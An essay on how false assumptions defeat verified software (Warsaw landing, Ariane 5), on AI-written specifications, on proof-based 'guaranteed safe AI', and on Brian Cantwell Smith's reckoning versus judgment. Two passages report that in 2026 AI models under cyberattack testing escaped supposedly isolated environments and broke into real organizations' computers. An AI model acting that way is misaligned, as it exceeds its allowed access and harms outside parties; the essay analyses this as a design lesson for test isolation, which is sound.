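| Spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h) |
| Reversers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main landing gears are turning faster than a speed that a computer calculates |

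Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress. Other crews had reported sudden changes of wind near the runway, so the pilots came in about 20 knots faster than usual, which left the wings carrying more of the aircraft's weight. They also tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

The aircraft registered the left wheels on the ground nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. They may have touched the runway earlier, but too lightly to compress the shock absorber. During those nine seconds the pilots pressed the brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but neither worked. Once the aircraft registered the left wheels, the spoilers and reversers started soon afterwards, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds. By then the tyres were sliding on a film of water, as they probably had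 been from the start.

The link between the domain model and the world failed. The computers apparently applied their conditions exactly, but the designers had in effect assumed that a landed aircraft soon has either enough weight on both sides or fast-turning wheels on both sides. For nine seconds, this one met neither condition. A looser definition of landing would also have been risky, because an aircraft that has bounced back into the air might give the same readings as one that has landed lightly.

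The speeds in the report allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. Between the left wheels' recorded touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 79.2 to 37.0 metres per second over 1,257 metres. Its average deceleration was therefore

(79.2² − 37.0²) / (2 × 1,257) ≈ 1.95 m/s²

If the aircraft had slowed at this rate from the moment its right wheels touched down, at 87.5 metres per second, it would have needed 87.5² / (2 × 1.95) ≈ 1,960 metres to stop. It had 2,030 metres, so the pilots might just have stopped in time, though tyres grip a wet runway less well at higher speeds.

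The margin was so small that a slower approach or an earlier touchdown could also have prevented the accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw described the computers' delay but also criticized the crew. The pilots didn't act on a cockpit display showing a tailwind above the aircraft's limit, and they tried to brake when they should have taken off again. They were relying partly on the control tower's wind report, which was out of date because a storm front was crossing the airport as they landed.

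### Software from an older rocket

Designers can also start with a true assumption and then reuse the program where it is false. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The investigators' report, Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to two navigation units that were almost the same as those on the earlier Ariane 4:

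1. Each unit ran a routine that helped to align it before launch. The routine went on running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because on Ariane 4 this had allowed a quick restart if someone interrupted the countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need it.
2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit form whose largest value is 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
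3. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this sort. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason, a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main unit sent out a pattern of bits describing its error. The rocket's central computer took the pattern for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

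In the last step, the central computer misinterpreted a set of bits, much as CompCert's front end did. But the domain model had already failed to match the world. Engineers had identified seven numbers whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed that these three had physical limits or a large safety margin. There was no sign that they had checked this belief against any trajectory. The companies involved had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so the units' supplier could fully meet it without considering the rocket that would carry them.

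The Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the units' software (quoted in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*). *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss as a case study in system engineering. Looking for the cause in the whole system seems better than looking in the program alone, since the same conversion had been harmless on Ariane 4.

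A proof might have prevented this accident, even though the false assumption was about the world. Proving that the conversion was safe would have required the precondition that the number lies between −32,768 and 32,767. Someone could then have compared this limit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which the project already had. The Board thought a written statement of the units' limits would have served this purpose. At Thule, by contrast, the designers would have had to think of the moon themselves to find the false assumption.

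Feeding the expected Ariane 5 trajectory into a real navigation unit on the ground would also have revealed the failure. The project simulated complete flights many times, but it used software that imitated the navigation units instead of the real ones. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this, but thought it risky to infer from the units' own tests and their use on Ariane 4 that they were sound.

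Warsaw and Ariane 5 illustrate how a false assumption can make a program fail even when it meets its specification, but they don't show how often this happens. Investigators wrote the accident reports because an aircraft and a rocket crashed. The aircraft at Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights, and nobody investigated the landings on which its braking logic worked. People who write about the limits of specifications also choose accidents that illustrate those limits. To compare how often false assumptions and ordinary programming errors cause failures, researchers would need a sample of failures chosen without regard to cause and a count of the flights that went well.

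### When an AI system writes the specification

A language model can write a program, a specification and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. A proof checker can reject any invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the model to have written a valid one. But the checker can't check whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

Suppose a nurse asks for a program that removes duplicates from a patient's list of medicines, and the list is "aspirin, insulin, aspirin". The model could write any of these specifications:

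| Specification | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| No medicine appears twice in the output | codeine |
| The same, and every medicine in the output was in the input | insulin |
| Both of these, and every medicine in the input is in the output | none for this list |

The third specification may be too strict, even though it looks right. If the patient takes different doses of insulin in the morning and at night, the list should contain insulin twice, but a program that satisfies the specification will remove one entry. The model can't determine from the word "duplicates" whether to keep both entries. It needs an answer from the nurse or information about how hospitals write prescriptions.

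To measure how often AI-written specifications are too weak or too strict, researchers need outputs that people have already judged. The share of specifications with a valid proof would be a poor substitute, because it is easy to prove that a program satisfies a weak specification. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first two specifications in the table.

Engineers can look for weak specifications by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that did this for IronFleet by disabling parts of the code at random. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to remove the protection against repeated requests without failing verification. The tool can find such changes, but a person still has to decide whether they matter.

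Verification is probably also less reliable when one model writes both the program and the specification. The protection that Fonseca and colleagues described depends on the programmer's errors not matching the gaps in the specification. If a model misunderstands the nurse and writes both from the same misunderstanding, they will match and the proof will succeed. Asking the nurse to judge a few sample outputs may be a better check than asking her to read the formulas, especially if the samples are cases where plausible specifications would require different outputs.

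### Guarantees based on a world model

Dalrymple and others have proposed using proofs to control AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three components. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them. A *safety specification* states what must or must not happen. A *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

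The proposal resembles Zave and Jackson's formula. The world model supplies the domain assumptions, the safety specification states a requirement about the world, and the verifier supplies the proof. This answers one of Smith's complaints, because the guarantee covers effects outside the computer. But engineers must get all three components right, and Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in the corresponding parts of verified systems. Most were in the systems' connections to their surroundings, which the world model would have to describe.

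A limit on the probability of harm doesn't remove this difficulty. Let ε be the verifier's limit when the world model is adequate, and let η be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Harm is certain at worst when the model is wrong, so

P(harm) ≤ (1 − η)ε + η ≤ ε + η

Suppose ε is one in a million and η is one in a hundred. The total is then about one in a hundred, and a verifier ten times as strict would barely change it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows engineers to use many world models, each with its own probability, which moves some of η into the calculation. They still have to estimate the chance that every model on their list is wrong.

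Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can model human behaviour adequately, which would rule out the proposal wherever people are involved. This objection is too strong, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't require a complete model of the world, only one with enough detail for the specification and the setting. It also recommends that the model err on the side of caution where possible, as the Cousots' intervals do. Engineers who put a detector in the junction to protect the slow tractor didn't have to predict any driver's behaviour, though they had to trust the detector.

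The objection is more convincing for an AI system that can take many kinds of action among people. Its designers would have to state what counts as harm, and the system might sacrifice anything they left out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The world model would also have to include every relevant effect of the system's actions, some of which the system might discover before its designers did.

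A similar failure happened in 2026, though it involved no proof. AI companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems. Some of the test environments were connected to the outside world, although their designers had assumed they were isolated, and the models broke into the computers of real organizations. Unlike the moon in the Thule case, a model in such a test is searching for weaknesses, and if it tries many ways to break into computers, it is quite likely to try one that leads outside the test. Engineers can check this kind of assumption directly by trying to reach the outside from within the environment before the test and monitoring its connections during the test.

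## Smith on objects, registration and judgment

In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that the world does not come divided into objects, and that a theory of representation has to explain how anyone comes to find objects in it rather than assume they are there. Writers on grounding start by assuming a set of objects. Harnad, for example, asked what connects the word "horse" to horses, and took it for granted that horses were already there as separate things for the word to fit. People who write world models for AI systems also have to decide first what the world contains, such as vehicles, patients or computers.

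Smith applied this idea to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and concluded that no existing approach would lead to genuine intelligence. AI systems have become far more capable since then. Whether this counts against his conclusion depends on what he meant by genuine intelligence, which he explained partly through his theory of objects.

### How many redwoods

In *God, Approximately* (2009), Smith describes an old redwood with younger trees of all sizes, from shoots to large trees, growing from its roots. A biologist can explain how all this wood grows without deciding whether it is one tree or many. But a forester who has to number each tree must choose a rule, such as counting every trunk thicker than her arm. Similarly, when a bacterium divides, a biologist doesn't need to know whether it died or survived as one of the two new ones, though Smith remarks that the answer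 might matter if bacteria left their property to the eldest child.

He makes the same point about gravity. Newton's law, F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*², treats each mass as a single thing at a single point. Strictly, every part of one mass pulls on every part of the other, so the force on the first mass is a sum over all pairs of parts:

**F** = G ∫∫ ρ₁(**x**) ρ₂(**y**) (**y** − **x**) / |**y** − **x**|³ d**x** d**y**

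where ρ₁ and ρ₂ give the density of matter at each point. This formula works for any two separate regions of space, whether or not anyone regards their contents as objects.

The simpler law can be very inaccurate. Suppose a dumbbell has two one-kilogram ends, one 1 metre from a small weight and the other 3 metres away in the same direction. If we treat the dumbbell as a single two-kilogram object at its centre, 2 metres away, its pull on the weight is proportional to 2/2² = 0.5. Adding the pulls of the two ends gives 1/1² + 1/3² ≈ 1.11, more than twice as much. Physicists can treat the sun as a point when they calculate orbits, but only because they have shown that the error is small.

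Smith concludes that science does not treat the world in terms of objects. This seems too strong, since an ecologist who studies wolves has to count wolves. But the redwood example shows that people may need to divide something into objects for one purpose and not for another.

Smith uses *registration* to mean finding the world to be a certain way. *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (Toribio, 1999), a critical review of Smith's 1996 book, quotes his explanation that to register is to "parse, make sense of as, find there to be, structure". Registration doesn't always produce objects. Someone who notices that it is raining has registered something, but no object does the raining. A community can share a way of registering the world, as foresters share a rule for counting trees.

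Smith thought that the world limits how people can register it. If people with different beliefs lived in different worlds, he pointed out, one group's bombs could not kill another group's families. There is one world, and any way of dividing it up can fail. He wanted a position between the view that objects are simply there for us to discover and the view that we invent them.

### Finding what the designer put in

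Smith says a theorist makes an *inscription error* by writing assumptions about what exists into a system, then reading them back off the system as if they were a discovery. Engineers would make this error if they built a robot with separate records for chairs, tables and floors, then announced that the robot has the concept of a chair. Toribio's example is AM, Douglas Lenat's mathematics program. AM was extremely successful, but Lenat later conceded that this was mainly because of his notation, since the programming language Lisp already contained a good deal of mathematical knowledge.

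Researchers can make a similar mistake about systems that learn. The first linear probes of the Othello network failed because researchers had assumed that it sorted discs by colour, as people do, and the failure was a clue that they were wrong. Such a mistake is harder to detect with a language model, because it learned from text in which people had already divided up the world. If researchers find a state for chairs with a probe, they can't infer that the network would have picked out chairs without human help.

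Smith tried to avoid this error in his own theory. He wanted to explain how the world comes to contain both subjects, who represent things, and objects for them to represent, so he could not assume either at the start. Instead, he wrote about an *s-region* and an *o-region*, parts of the world that might develop into a subject and an object.

### A flower that keeps turning

Smith illustrates the start of this development with an imaginary "super-sunflower". According to a popular belief he borrows, ordinary sunflowers turn to follow the sun, stop when it goes behind a tree, and have to catch up when it comes out again. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute while the sun is hidden. Lucy Keer discusses this and two other examples from the book in the blog post *The middle distance* (drossbucket, 2019).

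Suppose a redwood hides the sun for 40 minutes, and that one of the super-sunflowers turns a little too slowly, at 0.2 degrees per minute:

| Minutes since the sun disappeared | Sun has moved | Ordinary sunflower has turned | Super-sunflower has turned | Slow super-sunflower has turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 20 | 5° | 0° | 5° | 4° |
| 40 | 10° | 0° | 10° | 8° |

While the sun is out, its light drives the ordinary sunflower directly. Smith thinks there is no need to speak of representation here, any more than with a metal strip that bends as it warms. The super-sunflower stays coordinated with the sun even when the sun isn't affecting it. Smith calls this *non-effective tracking* and regards it as the forerunner of meaning. The flower has to maintain the coordination itself, because the sun does nothing to stay in line with it. Nothing guarantees that the flower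 will turn at the right speed, so it can now get the sun's position wrong, as the slow one does by two degrees.

Separation can't be the only source of error, though. On a teleosemantic account, an ordinary sunflower that turns towards a bright lamp makes a mistake even while the lamp is shining on it. Smith's example better supports the claim that a creature gains something by keeping track of what it can't currently detect.

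His second example is a computer that stores a string of 32 bits, 19 of which are 1s, together with a six-bit check code, 010011, which is 19 in binary. If a cosmic ray turns one of the 1s into a 0, the string has only 18 and no longer matches the code, so the computer can detect the damage. The code would be useless if it changed at random. It would also be useless if every change in the string changed the code, because the code would then become 010010 and match the damaged string. The code has to keep matching the original string without being physically tied to it.

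Smith calls this position between rigid connection and complete irrelevance the *middle distance*, and argues that only certain kinds of world allow it. In a world entirely of interlocking gears, no part could move without moving all the others, so nothing could keep track of an absent thing. If the world were instead made of particles that drift without ever interacting, there would be no connection to maintain. Our world has what Smith calls "flex or slop", so people in Helsinki can play loud jazz without disturbing monks in Montana. For the same reason, someone can work out on paper, without lifting the piano, how to get it up the stairs.

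The super-sunflower still doesn't represent the sun as an object. If a different sun came out from behind the tree in the right place, the flower would treat it like the old one. Smith says a creature must *exploit* its separation from a thing as well as compensate for it. Keer reports on drossbucket that Smith's concrete examples stop here, but one of her readers suggested what he might have meant. Someone who sees a fish in a stream can go home for a net, ask a friend to heat the pan, and come back to catch the fish. Each step makes sense only if the fish goes on existing while nobody is looking at it.

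### Reckoning and judgment

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* begins with "first-wave" AI researchers, who assumed that the world comes already divided into objects. They wrote symbols for those objects and rules for reasoning about them. A review of the book in the London Review of Books discusses Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down all of common sense in this form. To record that Martin Luther burned a papal bull, Cyc's designers had to distinguish his followers' gathering from the burning, and the document from the pope's authority. After more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc contained over 24 million facts but had not brought the hoped-for advance in machine understanding.

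Smith contrasts a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water. On the map, each island has an outline and is easy to count. In the photograph, it is often unclear where an island ends, and the number of islands depends on how much detail one includes. "Second-wave" AI, which uses neural networks, can start from the photograph. Smith thought these networks did better than earlier AI because nobody had to decide in advance what counts as an island.

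But Smith denied that recognizing islands or cats was enough to represent them as objects. drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes his example, in which someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the file ends up on the trickster's stick. Smith objects that the computer can't distinguish a particular stick from the description "whatever is in slot A".

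An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but the trickster might copy that too. A perfect copy would fool a person too, so the difference Smith has in mind can appear only over a longer time. When the trickster later produces the original stick, its owner understands that there were two sticks all along and that her file is on the original.

Smith used *reckoning* for what computers do. A reckoning system manipulates representations, often with great power, but it doesn't understand what they are about and can't hold them accountable to the world. He used *judgment* for "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and compared it to the Greek idea of practical wisdom. A system with judgment knows the difference between an object and a representation of it. When the two don't match, it *defers* to the object, accepting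 that the representation has to change. It can also tell the actual from the merely possible and the impossible.

Smith added that the system must care whether it is right. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of his for over 30 years, quotes several passages on this in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026). His argument seems to run as follows:

1. A system takes something to be an object only if it recognizes that it could be wrong about it.
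2. If a mistake matters only to the people who use the system, then right and wrong exist for them and not for the system.
3. So being right has to matter to the system itself.

This resembles the usual view that the coin detector's state is mistaken only relative to its owners' purposes. Smith took the wording of his demand from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with computers is that they don't "give a damn".

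Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021), illustrates the point with a cat. A network can label a picture as a cat, but a person might refuse to apply the label because the cat would then become dinner, while knowing that the refusal could offend the host. Schrier suggests that what AI lacks may be a body that suffers the consequences of its mistakes, since even simple animals can die from theirs. Smith did not rule out artificial judgment in principle. He feared that people would rely on reckoning systems for tasks that need judgment, and would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect less of human thought.

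### Whether the theory of objects is circular

Several sympathetic readers found Smith hard to follow. Mitchell calls the 1996 book "a bit impenetrable". Wilson (2019), reviewing Smith's later book, had to look up "distal", which Smith uses for "remote". Keer, writing on drossbucket, had a more serious difficulty, because she often couldn't tell whether Smith was describing a specific mechanism or a general vision that someone would have to fill in later.

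Toribio's main objection is that Smith breaks his own rule that a theory of representation must assume no objects at all, not even a division between subject and world. The s-region and the o-region are already two things with a boundary between them. Smith called them a temporary device, but Toribio doubts that he ever manages to do without them. Smith also appeals to social practices to explain how people settle on particular objects, but a society consists of people, who are objects too.

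She makes this more precise by comparing Smith's account with the mathematics of how systems change. A pendulum with some friction always comes to rest hanging straight down, and mathematicians call such a resting state an *attractor*. One could think of objects as attractors, stable patterns that emerge from a changing world. But to find the pendulum's attractor, somebody first has to choose what to measure, here its angle and speed. Smith can't simply make such a choice, as a scientist may, because it would already divide the world in one particular way.

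Toribio adds that the theory does little to explain language or how concepts combine in reasoning. She leaves open whether Smith has a theory of representation or only a list of conditions such a theory should meet.

The circularity objection seems right about the most ambitious part of Smith's project, which is to derive objects from a world that has none. It is a much weaker objection to the rest. An engineer can use the check code, or ask whether a robot keeps track of a cup behind a box, while assuming that cups and boxes exist. The warning about inscription errors doesn't depend on the metaphysics either.

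### Whether getting things right requires caring

The check code also creates a problem for Smith's later claim. When the code and the string disagree, a computer can discard the string and request a new copy. It has then deferred to the world in a simple way, without caring about anything. A defender of Smith can answer that people designed the code because they cared. But a frog's visual system had no designer, and on a teleosemantic account its state can be mistaken even if the mistake doesn't matter to the frog. If that account is right, step 2 of Smith's argument is false, because a system can have its own standard of right and wrong without caring about it.

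People who care also make mistakes, sometimes because they care too much about one outcome. Smith called judgment dispassionate for this reason. But this means caring is not enough to get things right, and chess programs show that it isn't always necessary.

For someone choosing between a person and a program, the mistakes each is likely to make may matter more than which of them cares. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour and ten are in the wrong patient's file. A radiologist misses five tumours but notices all ten misfiled scans, while a program misses three tumours and notices none of the misfiled scans.

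| | Tumours missed | Misfiled scans missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, ten misfiled scans | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Program, ten misfiled scans | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Radiologist, one misfiled scan | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Program, one misfiled scan | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Smith's worry about reckoning is reasonable in the first case, because the program is better at its task but misses a problem outside it. In the second case, the hospital would make fewer mistakes with the program. An engineer might also modify the program to compare each scan with the patient's earlier ones, which would remove much of the radiologist's advantage without making the program care.

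People who are capable of judgment don't always use it. A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay complained of attorneys who don't check their references and cite court cases that an AI system made up. He saw this as Smith's first fear coming true. But those attorneys were capable of judgment, and a simple program that looked up each reference would have served their clients better.

Judgment is also hard to test for. Smith gave no procedure for telling which tasks need it, and people tend to revise their view of a task once a machine can do it. They once admired rapid mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, and now think of it as mechanical. If every success by a machine counts as reckoning because a machine achieved it, no result could count against Smith's view.

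### AI systems since 2019

Mitchell thinks Smith's verdict on judgment still holds. She classes AI systems' achievements as reckoning, including gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code, predictions of protein structure and fluent conversation. She argues that language models were "handed the world on a silver platter", because people had already registered it in the text the models learned from. She also says, as her own view, that the models have no self for which anything is at stake.

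Mitchell borrows an image from a paper by Deb Raji and others, who took it from a children's book. A Muppet visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms he finds a door marked "Everything Else", opens it, and is outside. Mitchell says AI still can't deal reliably with what lies behind that door, because it lacks the kind of world model that lets people cope with new situations.

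Andrew Ng took the opposite view of world models, based on the Othello experiments. He and Mitchell may partly be using the term differently, since an internal model of an Othello board helps only with Othello. Mitchell's claim is plausible if it is about reliability in unfamiliar situations, where some of the taxi networks also failed, but it is too strong if it means that AI systems have no internal models at all.

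Other sceptics disagree with Smith about what machine learning lacks. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis think it needs the symbolic reasoning of first-wave AI. A reviewer who discussed their book alongside Smith's in the London Review of Books in early 2021 wrote that statistical methods had trouble with the meaning of longer passages and had come nowhere near the flexibility of human intelligence. Language models now summarize and discuss long documents, so the doubt about longer passages has little force.

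Schrier's account of the limits of AI is out of date too. He wrote in 2021 that no existing algorithm could, even in principle, object to an impossible input or express moral outrage. Language models now routinely flag questions that make no sense, and they refuse requests on moral grounds. This doesn't refute Smith, who expected reckoning to become much more powerful. But it shows that Schrier, a careful reader of Smith's book, drew a line between reckoning and judgment that machines soon crossed, at least in their output.

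Smith also wrote that no approach had begun to address how to develop judgment. That claim is more doubtful now than it was in 2019. Developers now tune language models to admit uncertainty and weigh harm, which looks like an attempt at part of the judgment he described. Mitchell could reply, as Cojocariu did about grounding, that tuning rewards a network for satisfying its raters and doesn't give it any commitment of its own.

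During tests in 2026, models broke into real organizations' computers, carrying on with an exercise after it had stopped being one. This may be an example of what Smith feared, but to use it as evidence about judgment, we would need to know whether the models had signs that the computers were real and went on anyway. The designers had also believed that the tests were isolated, and a person who had been told the same thing might have made the same mistake.

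No list of achievements can show whether anything matters to a language model. Because it learned from the writing of people who care, it might produce the words "I care" whether or not it does. Mistakes don't prove indifference, since people who care make them too.

Some of the abilities that Smith included in judgment are easier to study, such as noticing that one's own categories don't fit. Researchers could give a system the records of a university whose software assumes that nobody is both an instructor and a student, then add a case like Haugeland's without drawing attention to it. The system might keep reporting that the instructor isn't enrolled, or it might work out that the two labels belong to one man and that the assumption is false. The researchers would need many such cases, preferably ones that the system's developers had never thought of. Smith would still ask whether being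 right mattered to the system, which this experiment couldn't show.
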